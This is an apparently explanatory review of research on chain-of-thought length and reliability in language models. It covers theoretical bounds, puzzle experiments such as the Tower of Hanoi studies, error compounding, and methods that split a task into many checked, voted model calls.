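A Turing machine is an inefficient way to run most programs because its head has to travel along the tape to reach each piece of data, while a computer can fetch any memory cell in one step. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on a computer and can take 10 million on a Turing machine. A program that takes t steps on a computer may need about t² steps on a Turing machine, so a transformer simulating the Turing machine may need about t² tokens, or 10¹² for a million-step program.

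*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) avoids this penalty by simulating the program directly. After each instruction, the transformer writes the changed memory addresses and their new contents. If addresses and values are w bits long, an instruction takes about w tokens, or w² if the program also multiplies or divides. For a million steps, w is about 20, so the run takes about 20 million tokens, or up to 400 million with multiplication or division, again ignoring constants.

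Li and colleagues also prove that a chain that writes down every value can't do much better, since a number with w binary digits takes about w tokens in a small fixed alphabet. In a real model's vocabulary, two or three tokens can hold a 20-digit binary number, so this factor may matter little in practice. Their networks differ from standard transformers. One version gets wider as runs get longer, another adds a recurrent layer, and a third passes on vectors instead of written tokens.

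A suitable transformer can therefore match an ordinary algorithm's number of steps to within one or two logarithmic factors, though each step still takes far more computation.

### Erasing and summarising

When a function in a computer program returns its result, the computer discards the function's working and reuses the memory. Yang and colleagues give language models a similar ability. The model writes one marker before the working for a subtask, a second between the working and the result, and a third after the result. The software then deletes the markers and the working but keeps the result. Subtasks can contain further subtasks.

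To simulate any Turing machine this way, the model periodically replaces its text with a summary. Yang and colleagues call a summary complete if the model would continue from it exactly as it would from the full text. For a Turing machine, a complete summary must contain the tape, the state and the head position.

If the model wrote a new summary after every step, a machine with 1,000 cells would need about 1,000 tokens per step. Yang and colleagues' model writes one only when the text is twice as long as the summary would be. In the example, it starts from a 1,000-token summary and writes 1,000 steps before the next summary. Each step therefore takes two tokens on average, so a million-step run takes about two million tokens, and the window never has to hold more than about 3,000. Summaries also reduce the computation needed for attention, because a standard network compares every new token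 with all the others in the window. The run needs about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons if the window keeps a million tokens, and about 4 × 10⁹ with summaries.

Yang and colleagues tested erasing on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues which of five neighbours owns the fish. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a 25-million-parameter model solved 97% of the puzzles with erasing and 25% without, which is close to guessing. Erasing reduced the longest text the method had to hold from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. The comparison mainly measures the effect of running out of space in the window, since the researchers cut off any text that didn't fit. Both models had learned from worked solutions generated by a program.

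With a window of polynomial length, a model that erases can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. Without erasing, it can solve only those in P, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class. Erasing saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of steps, which can be enormous even for a machine with little memory. One with 1,000 binary cells can run for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps before it has to repeat itself.

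Brösamle and Eckstein showed in 2026 that summarising also works at the low precision of real models, again with about t tokens and a window of about s. The number of layers then grows with the logarithm of s instead of t, so in the example it is proportional to 10 instead of 20. This helps explain their Sudoku result, since the summary stayed about the same length however long the search took.

A complete summary is easy to define for a tape or a Sudoku grid, but much harder to define for a legal analysis or a research project, where nobody can list in advance which details will matter. The theorem gives the resources needed for summarising once a complete summary exists, but it doesn't show how to write one for such work.

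### Moving steps into hidden states

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) uses a looped transformer's repeated passes through its layers to carry out several steps of a queue construction like Li and Wang's for each written token. With three levels of queues and no looping, the example takes 10 tokens per machine step, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10, and ten million tokens in all. If each token covers ten steps of the construction, the total falls to one million and the window shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 100.

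Looping can't reduce the total below about one token per step of the original machine, because the number of loops can't exceed, up to constant factors, the number of tokens per machine step that the unlooped version needs. It also doesn't save computation, since ten passes through the block replace ten written tokens. The network's internal cache still stores all 1,000 cells, spread over the ten passes.

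Looping makes the length of the visible chain a worse measure of the work done. In the example, counting tokens would understate the number of sequential steps tenfold. This may also apply to GPT-6 Astra, which is partly looped, but Zhou and Lu make no claim about deployed models and ran no experiments. They also assume that the input is already in the cache, suitably arranged, and don't count the work of putting it there. They suspect that heavily looped computation is hard to learn, because training on text would show the model only every tenth step.

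### Problems that need long chains

If every algorithm for a problem is slow, every chain of thought that solves it must be long, since otherwise a computer could solve the problem faster by running the transformer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guarantees some problems need chains longer than n², n³ or any other power of the input length n. But mathematicians can hardly ever prove that a specific problem in P needs more than linear time, so the method gives almost no useful bounds for particular tasks.

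In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds on the length of a chain of thought without relying on any conjecture. They use a simplified transformer in which each attention head takes its information from exactly one token. One problem they study is parity, which is deciding whether a string of n binary digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A chain that writes down the running result after each digit takes n tokens, and they prove that no chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

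The proof fixes some of the digits to draw attention away from the rest. The whole input can influence which token an attention head selects, so in principle a single head's output might depend on every digit. Amiri and colleagues show that after fixing a suitable small share of the digits, each number in the network, and therefore each token of the chain, depends on only a few of the remaining digits, however long the string is. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can fix all the digits that affect any of its tokens and still have some left over. The model's answer is then the same whatever the leftover digits are. But flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the model must get some strings wrong.

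The same method gives linear lower bounds on chain length for multiplication, for finding the median of a list, and for deciding whether one point in a network can reach another. A chain for multiplying two N-digit numbers can't be much shorter than N tokens, and Amiri and colleagues construct one of about N log N, compared with N² for the school method. They also trained small transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 digits. The models still succeeded when the chain gave only every second or third running result, but not when it left out many more. Using dots instead of the intermediate results helped much less.

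These bounds hold for any weights, but only with this type of attention. Parity and the median are in TC⁰, and transformers that can average precisely over many tokens may compute them without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic design could use much shorter chains that training can find.

Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit how much information can move through the model. Wherever the text is split in two, the model can use only a fixed number of bits summarising the first part, plus a fixed number of individual tokens from it, to produce the next token. Under this limit, deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s takes a number of tokens proportional to its length. A transformer with exact arithmetic could do it in one pass by averaging the digits and checking whether the result is above one half. The bound therefore matters only if real models can't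 carry information that precisely. GPT-5.2's token use on such tasks grows roughly linearly, which is consistent with this imprecision.

If the limit holds, any method that compresses reasoning to a fixed number of tokens must eventually fail on these tasks as the input grows. But a long input doesn't always require a long chain; for example, following 50 links through a table takes at most 50 tokens, however large the table is.

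Asymptotic lower bounds can also be irrelevant at realistic sizes. In 2024 Chen and colleagues proved, again without relying on a conjecture, that a transformer with a given number of layers can't apply a long enough series of functions in one pass once the prompt exceeds a certain length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that length for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and finds that the required number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

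### Serial steps and parallel samples

A model can generate a million tokens as one chain or as a thousand chains of a thousand tokens each. With enough chips, the short chains can run at the same time and finish about a thousand times sooner, but for some problems they can't replace the long one.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if it has no circuit of manageable size whose number of levels grows only like a power of log n. One likely example is predicting the state of a cell many rounds ahead in Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules describe the system, yet it can carry out any computation, and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting it. Another likely example is predicting where a large number of colliding particles will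 end up.

Extra samples make a computation wider but not deeper. Chains of logarithmic length stay within TC⁰, even when polynomially many run in parallel, because a majority vote adds only one more level. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such vote can track the five cups through shuffle sequences of every length. Guessing doesn't make up for the missing steps either. If a short chain has to guess the results of 20 steps, each with two equally likely outcomes, about one sample in a million gets them all right. The cups have only 120 possible final orders, so 120 different guesses must include the correct one, but identifying it still requires following the shuffles.

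*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that if a chain raises accuracy above what any transformer could reach without it, later tokens in the chain must depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs require more of these dependent steps. In experiments on problems like the five cups, small transformers were always right with a chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

Liu and colleagues rely on the unproved assumption that some problems in P are inherently serial. They also note that a problem can be serial in the worst case while most practical instances have parallel solutions or good approximations. Other tasks look serial but can be done largely in parallel. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which the model repeatedly finds the previous occurrence of a token and moves to the token after it. Taking sixteen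 of these hops one at a time requires sixteen steps, but a network can compute one hop from every position at once, then combine hops into jumps of two, four, eight and sixteen. The number of layers therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers on the task and found the same pattern.

The main difficulty in a search problem such as 3-SAT is the number of possibilities, which separate samples can explore in parallel if answers are easy to check. Real models may also make poor use of extra serial steps. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that parallel samples raised coverage more than repeated self-revision did for the same number of tokens. This is consistent with the theory, because revising a finished answer 40 times differs from solving a problem that needs 40 dependent steps. Parallel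 sampling also has limits. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once a model has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute.

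## Experiments: single reasoning runs on puzzles of growing size

Theorems give the number of steps a computation needs if every step is correct. Trained models make mistakes, and researchers can use puzzles of adjustable size to measure how often. They keep the rules fixed, add more disks or numbers, and record how accuracy and token use change as the computation gets longer. A program can generate new instances and check every move, so researchers can also find the first mistake in a failed attempt.

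The results are weak evidence of how useful the models are at work. A spreadsheet can add up 500 numbers, and few jobs consist of following fixed rules with no chance to correct a mistake. But many long tasks depend on getting many steps right in a row, and the puzzles test that ability on its own.

### Apple's four puzzles

The most widely debated experiment of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

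| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; an actor may meet another actor's agent only if their own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
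| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks, moving only the top ones | Roughly proportional to n |

The experiments compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better, and their lead grew with puzzle size. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero, even when the researchers gave both the same token budget and counted a puzzle as solved if any of several samples was correct. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

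The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but close to the point of collapse they began to use fewer, although they were mostly far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a basic limit on how far their effort can grow with difficulty.

They also checked the partial solutions inside Claude's chains of thought. With up to four disks, the chain often contained a correct solution early and then continued to wrong ones. With five to seven disks, correct solutions tended to come later. With eight or more, the chains contained almost no correct solutions, and the model often stuck to an early wrong attempt until it ran out of tokens.

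### Output limits and unsolvable instances

Several critics replied that the models had reached their token limit. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan estimate that each Hanoi move takes about eight tokens. At that rate, a full solution for 13 disks needs 65,528 tokens, which exceeds the limit even before any reasoning. Results for towers that tall therefore don't measure reasoning ability, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks.

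But a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,000 tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. He quotes an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". He also notes that on towers with many disks the models skip the working and go straight to the list of moves, which could explain part of the fall in reasoning tokens.

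Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports in its appendix that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list. Stopping early may therefore account for some of the failures on tall towers, but it can't account for wrong moves this early.

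The Decoder reports that Lawsen had Claude Opus 4 write his reply, meant it as a joke and later said that it contained many mistakes. One of its objections was correct, though. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original study had counted these instances as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, but their finding for this puzzle survived because accuracy had mostly collapsed from three pairs onwards. Khan and colleagues saw a related failure in OpenAI's o4-mini. Working without tools, it sometimes answered that solvable versions were logically impossible.

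### Compounding error

In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The result was much the same for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, which suggests that the models' prior knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi algorithm does not explain the lack of improvement. Supplying the method should have helped if finding it had been the main difficulty, so the models seem to have failed at carrying it out.

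A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the answer. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. For the Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
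| 13 | 8,191 | 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

A model with p = 99.9% has a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks but a 2% chance with twelve, although it is equally reliable on every move. Accuracy falls this sharply because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A sharp drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model stops reasoning beyond some level of difficulty. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticises the Apple study for overlooking mundane explanations like this one.

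A constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's data, though. It would put the first mistake in the Tower of Hanoi at about the same move with ten disks as with 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing it got only about four moves right, although it solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. River Crossing also leaves several legal moves to choose from at each step, while a short rule determines the next move in the Tower of Hanoi.

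Random sampling of tokens was not the main cause either. With sampling, DeepSeek's R1 had solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18% of attempts. When the researchers set it to pick the most probable token every time, it failed at eight disks.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) measured how accuracy falls with length in R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. In one task the models listed the first c moves for a ten-disk tower. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution was useless. Accuracy still collapsed, even though the prompt gave the rule for choosing the disk.

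The assumption of independent mistakes at a constant rate fitted these data badly. Raju and Netrapalli assume instead that small inaccuracies in attention add up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. When the text consists of many similar tokens, such as digits, the inaccuracies tend to point the same way, so the total grows in proportion to the length. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

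accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 30 steps, 63% at 100 and 11% at 300. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at 100 steps would give 87% at 30 and 25% at 300. The formula's curve stays flat for longer and then falls more steeply, so an accumulation of small errors looks even more like a sudden collapse.

The formula fitted nearly all the results. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted well again. A version of the formula in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well, so the data don't confirm the proposed mechanism. Still, the results show that accuracy can collapse even when the model has the algorithm and only has to apply it.

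### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the task. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

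Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. Either the text was getting too long, or the wrong totals already in it were causing new mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new value properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

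Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell as the researchers put more errors into the history, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn in training to produce likely continuations of a text, and another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums.

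The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. It may also help that the software removes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too. But this experiment altered only the answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't show that reasoning models are unaffected by a mistake within a single long chain of thought.

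Sinha and colleagues also calculate how many steps a model can complete at a given per-step accuracy p. If errors are independent, the limit is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps for a required success rate s. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at p = 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a benchmark of short questions by less than one percentage point, but it makes the longest task the model can complete ten times longer.

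One experiment gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up in a single run with at least 80% accuracy. Ordinary models that had to answer immediately managed no more than about six. The limit was over 100 for DeepSeek's R1, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, Claude would be making one mistake in about 1,900 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. Their accuracy per step would then differ by only 0.04 percentage points, even though GPT-5 handled about five times as many words.

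Because a model can add numbers in groups, the 2,176 steps don't all have to be done in sequence. The experiment is still direct evidence that longer reasoning lets models do longer computations, because without written steps they made hardly any progress. A majority vote among several samples helped only a little.

### Writing a program instead

A model can avoid most of these errors by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy with answers under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for this puzzle are also very common in training data.

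Khan and colleagues let o4-mini run Python code on a harder case, River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. The code was only useful in this example because o4-mini tested it. Its first method failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another, which worked. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tool, ran a flawed method and presented an invalid solution.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compares two frontier models with and without code execution on circuit problems of adjustable depth. Without code execution, both models' accuracy still collapsed on the deepest circuits. With it, they solved all ten shallow problems and remained much more reliable as depth increased.

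Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure step-by-step reasoning, and that running a standard program would have hidden it. That is a fair reason to forbid tools in their experiment. It also limits what the collapse can show about deployed agents, which can usually run code. For work that no program can do, such as comparing the arguments in two legal opinions, the model has to carry out the steps itself, and its reliability over long chains matters again. (Splitting a puzzle into many separate, checked calls is another way to limit the damage from a single error.)

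### Later models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all instances and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. On River Crossing, where the 2025 models had mostly failed at three pairs, only these two stayed reliable at the higher levels.

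All six models still had a point where accuracy fell sharply, most often between the third and fourth levels. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at level four. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it was by far the best at finding values that satisfy a logical formula. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube, and no model solved a Sudoku beyond the first level. Success on one puzzle was a poor predictor of success on another.

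Utsho and colleagues argue that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to brittle shortcuts. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi weakens this argument. It puts the chance of success at p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which also falls abruptly for a model that applies the right algorithm but makes rare mistakes. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their view. But their checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some of the failures may not have been failures of reasoning. The six models are also older than GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

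### When the next step is hard to find

Long answers are only one source of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a problem with fairly short answers, finding a path between two points in a network of one-way links. An ordinary program solves it in time proportional to the size of the network, so the number of moves doesn't grow exponentially as it does in the Tower of Hanoi.

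They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to know which first step is right. Suppose point 5 links to points 3 and 4, point 3 links to point 6, and point 4 links to point 1. A search for a path from 5 to 6 finds points 3 and 4 in the first round and point 6 in the second. The lookahead is two because it takes two rounds to learn that 3 is the right first step.

On NLGraph, an older test, the reasoning models o3-mini (from OpenAI) and R1 scored 99% and 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for DeepSeek V3. But the networks in NLGraph are densely linked, and the average lookahead is below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore built DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The reasoning models' accuracy on DeepRD dropped abruptly once the lookahead was large enough. They also failed on long networks without branches, where the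 model only has to follow the links.

The same thing happened when the researchers rewrote the networks as facts in English ("If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal") and asked only for the next step of a proof. The models also became much worse at judging whether real mathematical proofs were valid as the proofs got longer.

In the DeepRD study, Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the difficulty of questions that arise in large real databases and collections of proofs, which gives some idea of how much these limits matter in practice. Most questions were within the range the models could handle, but a minority were far outside it. One question about asteroids would need 177 links in a database drawn from Wikidata. A model could therefore be useful for most such questions but unreliable on the long ones, and average scores on easy tests would not reveal that unreliability.

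In some puzzles, the main difficulty is discovering the rule. In *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026), friends around a table raise or lower their hands each round according to a hidden rule that depends on their neighbours. The model reads a few rounds and predicts a later one. With seven friends and a simple rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 72% of the time one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead, so the extra steps barely reduced its accuracy. With 20 friends and a more complex rule, no model reached 10%, even though the models were shown more rounds. The formula pⁿ doesn't describe this kind of failure, but longer chains may still help by letting the model test more rules.

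### How accuracy and token use change with model size

If the errors come from carrying out the steps, a larger model might make fewer errors or need fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), using five versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by distillation, training smaller models on the outputs of the larger R1.

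The models had four tasks: add up n numbers, decide whether n brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of n binary digits contained an even or odd number of 1s, and pick out the number at a given position in a list. For each task, the researchers used 12 values of n from 2 to 500 and 100 random instances per value, so every model faced 4,800 problems. They repeated the experiment at three levels of sampling randomness and capped each answer at 75,000 tokens.

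Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with n. Laber and colleagues describe it with the formula

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) exp(−n/ν),

where p₀ is the accuracy for the smallest problems and p∞ is the level at which it bottoms out. For yes-or-no questions, p∞ can be as high as 50%, because a guess is right half the time. The number ν measures capability. It is the increase in n that cuts the accuracy above p∞ to about 37% of its previous value.

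For addition, ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p₀ were 100% and p∞ were zero, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly 2% of the time and the largest 76%. A constant error rate would also produce an exponential curve. If the error rate were constant, the smallest model would get each number right 96.3% of the time and the largest 99.7%. Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant rate fitted badly, but they tested stronger models on mostly different tasks, so the two studies don't settle which curve is right in general.

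Capability grew more slowly than model size. In the addition task, ν grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore increased the length of feasible problems by about 61%. The best estimate of the exponent was between zero and one in all four tasks.

To measure efficiency, the researchers counted tokens in correct answers only. Output length grew as a power of n. In the list task the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the answer 43% to 48% longer. The larger models did not clearly use fewer tokens. The exponent relating output length to model size in this task was −0.03, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.25. In the other tasks, model size had at most weak effects, some towards shorter answers and some towards longer ones. The 70-billion-parameter model does about 47 times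 as much computation per token as the smallest, so a correct answer of the same length takes about 47 times as much.

Laber and colleagues suggest that an algorithm needs a certain number of steps regardless of the model's size. This agrees with theoretical lower bounds on chain length for some tasks. They also point out that training usually rewards correct answers rather than short ones, which developers could change.

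The five models are small distilled models from an early generation, and the four tasks are very simple. The largest model is built on Meta's Llama and the other four on Alibaba's Qwen, so they differ in more than size. Because all five were trained on R1's outputs, they may also have learned to reason at similar length. The study is good evidence that adding parameters alone did not reduce token use in this family, but it can't show whether better training does, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

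## Experiments: long tasks split into many checked calls

In a single long run, one mistake can ruin all the later steps. This is one reason the reasoning models in Apple's study failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than about eight disks. An ordinary program can limit the damage by splitting the task into small pieces, calling the model several times on each piece and passing on only the reply it accepts. The model still makes mistakes, but most of them no longer reach the next step.

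### One call for each move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Most of them work at the AI lab of the IT company Cognizant. Their system, MAKER, repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. The program writes a prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out all earlier moves.
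2. The model replies with one move and the position that results from it.
3. If the reply is too long or in the wrong format, the program discards it and asks again.
4. Each remaining reply counts as a vote for its exact move and position. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move left it in place, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk.

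The program discarded malformed replies instead of repairing them, because bad formatting, like great length, is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for shorter replies and rose to about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens. In one case the model made an early mistake, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit. When the researchers tried repairing replies, they found more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

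### How many votes a move needs

Suppose a reply is right with probability p and, in the worst case for a vote, all the wrong replies agree with each other. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a series that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first series contains k more right votes, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The right answer therefore wins with probability

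1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 970,000 moves. The puzzle has 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of completing it without an error is only about a third. With k = 4, the vote is wrong once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%. The table gives the chance of an error-free run.

| Required lead k | p = 90% | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
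| 2 | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. With 30 disks the puzzle takes about a billion moves, 1,024 times as many as with 20. At p = 0.99, keeping the chance of success above 95% requires a lead of 6 instead of 4, so the whole job costs about 1,500 times as much.

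Voting only works if each call does very little. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and long replies rarely do. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. At p = 0.99 and the same k, 100 moves per call would cost 2.7 times as much as one, and 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much.

### The million-move run

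The researchers first measured several models on a random sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a trained chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors, but its higher price outweighed this advantage. For a 95% chance of success, GPT-4.1 mini needed k = 3. All 1,048,575 moves in the full run were correct.

The experiment took at least 3.1 million calls. Most replies were between about 256 and 750 tokens, so at OpenAI's list price of $1.60 per million output tokens, the output cost roughly $1,300 to $3,800, not counting the prompts. A conventional program can print the same list of moves at almost no cost.

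Apple's researchers had also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models they tested still failed, so the strategy alone doesn't explain the result. The splitting and voting seem to stop errors from compounding. But people had supplied the strategy, the division into steps and the format for the position. In its announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant says MAKER is about "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning for later work.

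Voting also relies on errors being independent, which was mostly true here. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes because the model kept making the same error. In the wrong sample replies, it mistook the disk at the wrong end of a list for the top disk on its peg, which led to the same illegal move each time.

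### Steps on which most votes are wrong

If the most common answer to a step is wrong, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 2% with k = 10.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. They supplied the strategy and made a separate call for each move, as in MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. On those, it usually chose the correct move but left one checker out of a long row of identical ones when it copied the board. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, so this problem doesn't arise, and o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move with up to 12 disks.

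The hard steps differed from model to model, and larger boards were not always harder. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 checkers per side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model a little more context only where it seems to need it. The program first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it prompts for the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already accepted and counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the disputed move. Voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

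Starting earlier helps because the error depends on how the model reaches a step. GPT-5.2 got one hard step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when two moves earlier. The table shows the results for o4-mini.

| Method | 11 checkers per side | 12 | 13 | Tokens per attempt with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
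| With voting (k = 3) | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

With 13 checkers the solution has only 195 moves, so LEAD used about 36,000 tokens per move. LEAD also needed some tuning, because on the largest boards the votes from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 were often unanimous but wrong. The researchers therefore raised the number of first-round votes to 70. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, this brought the total to 43.5 million tokens per attempt, 21 times as many as voting alone, though voting alone never succeeded. With Qwen3 on one board size, voting alone succeeded 100% of the time and LEAD 84%.

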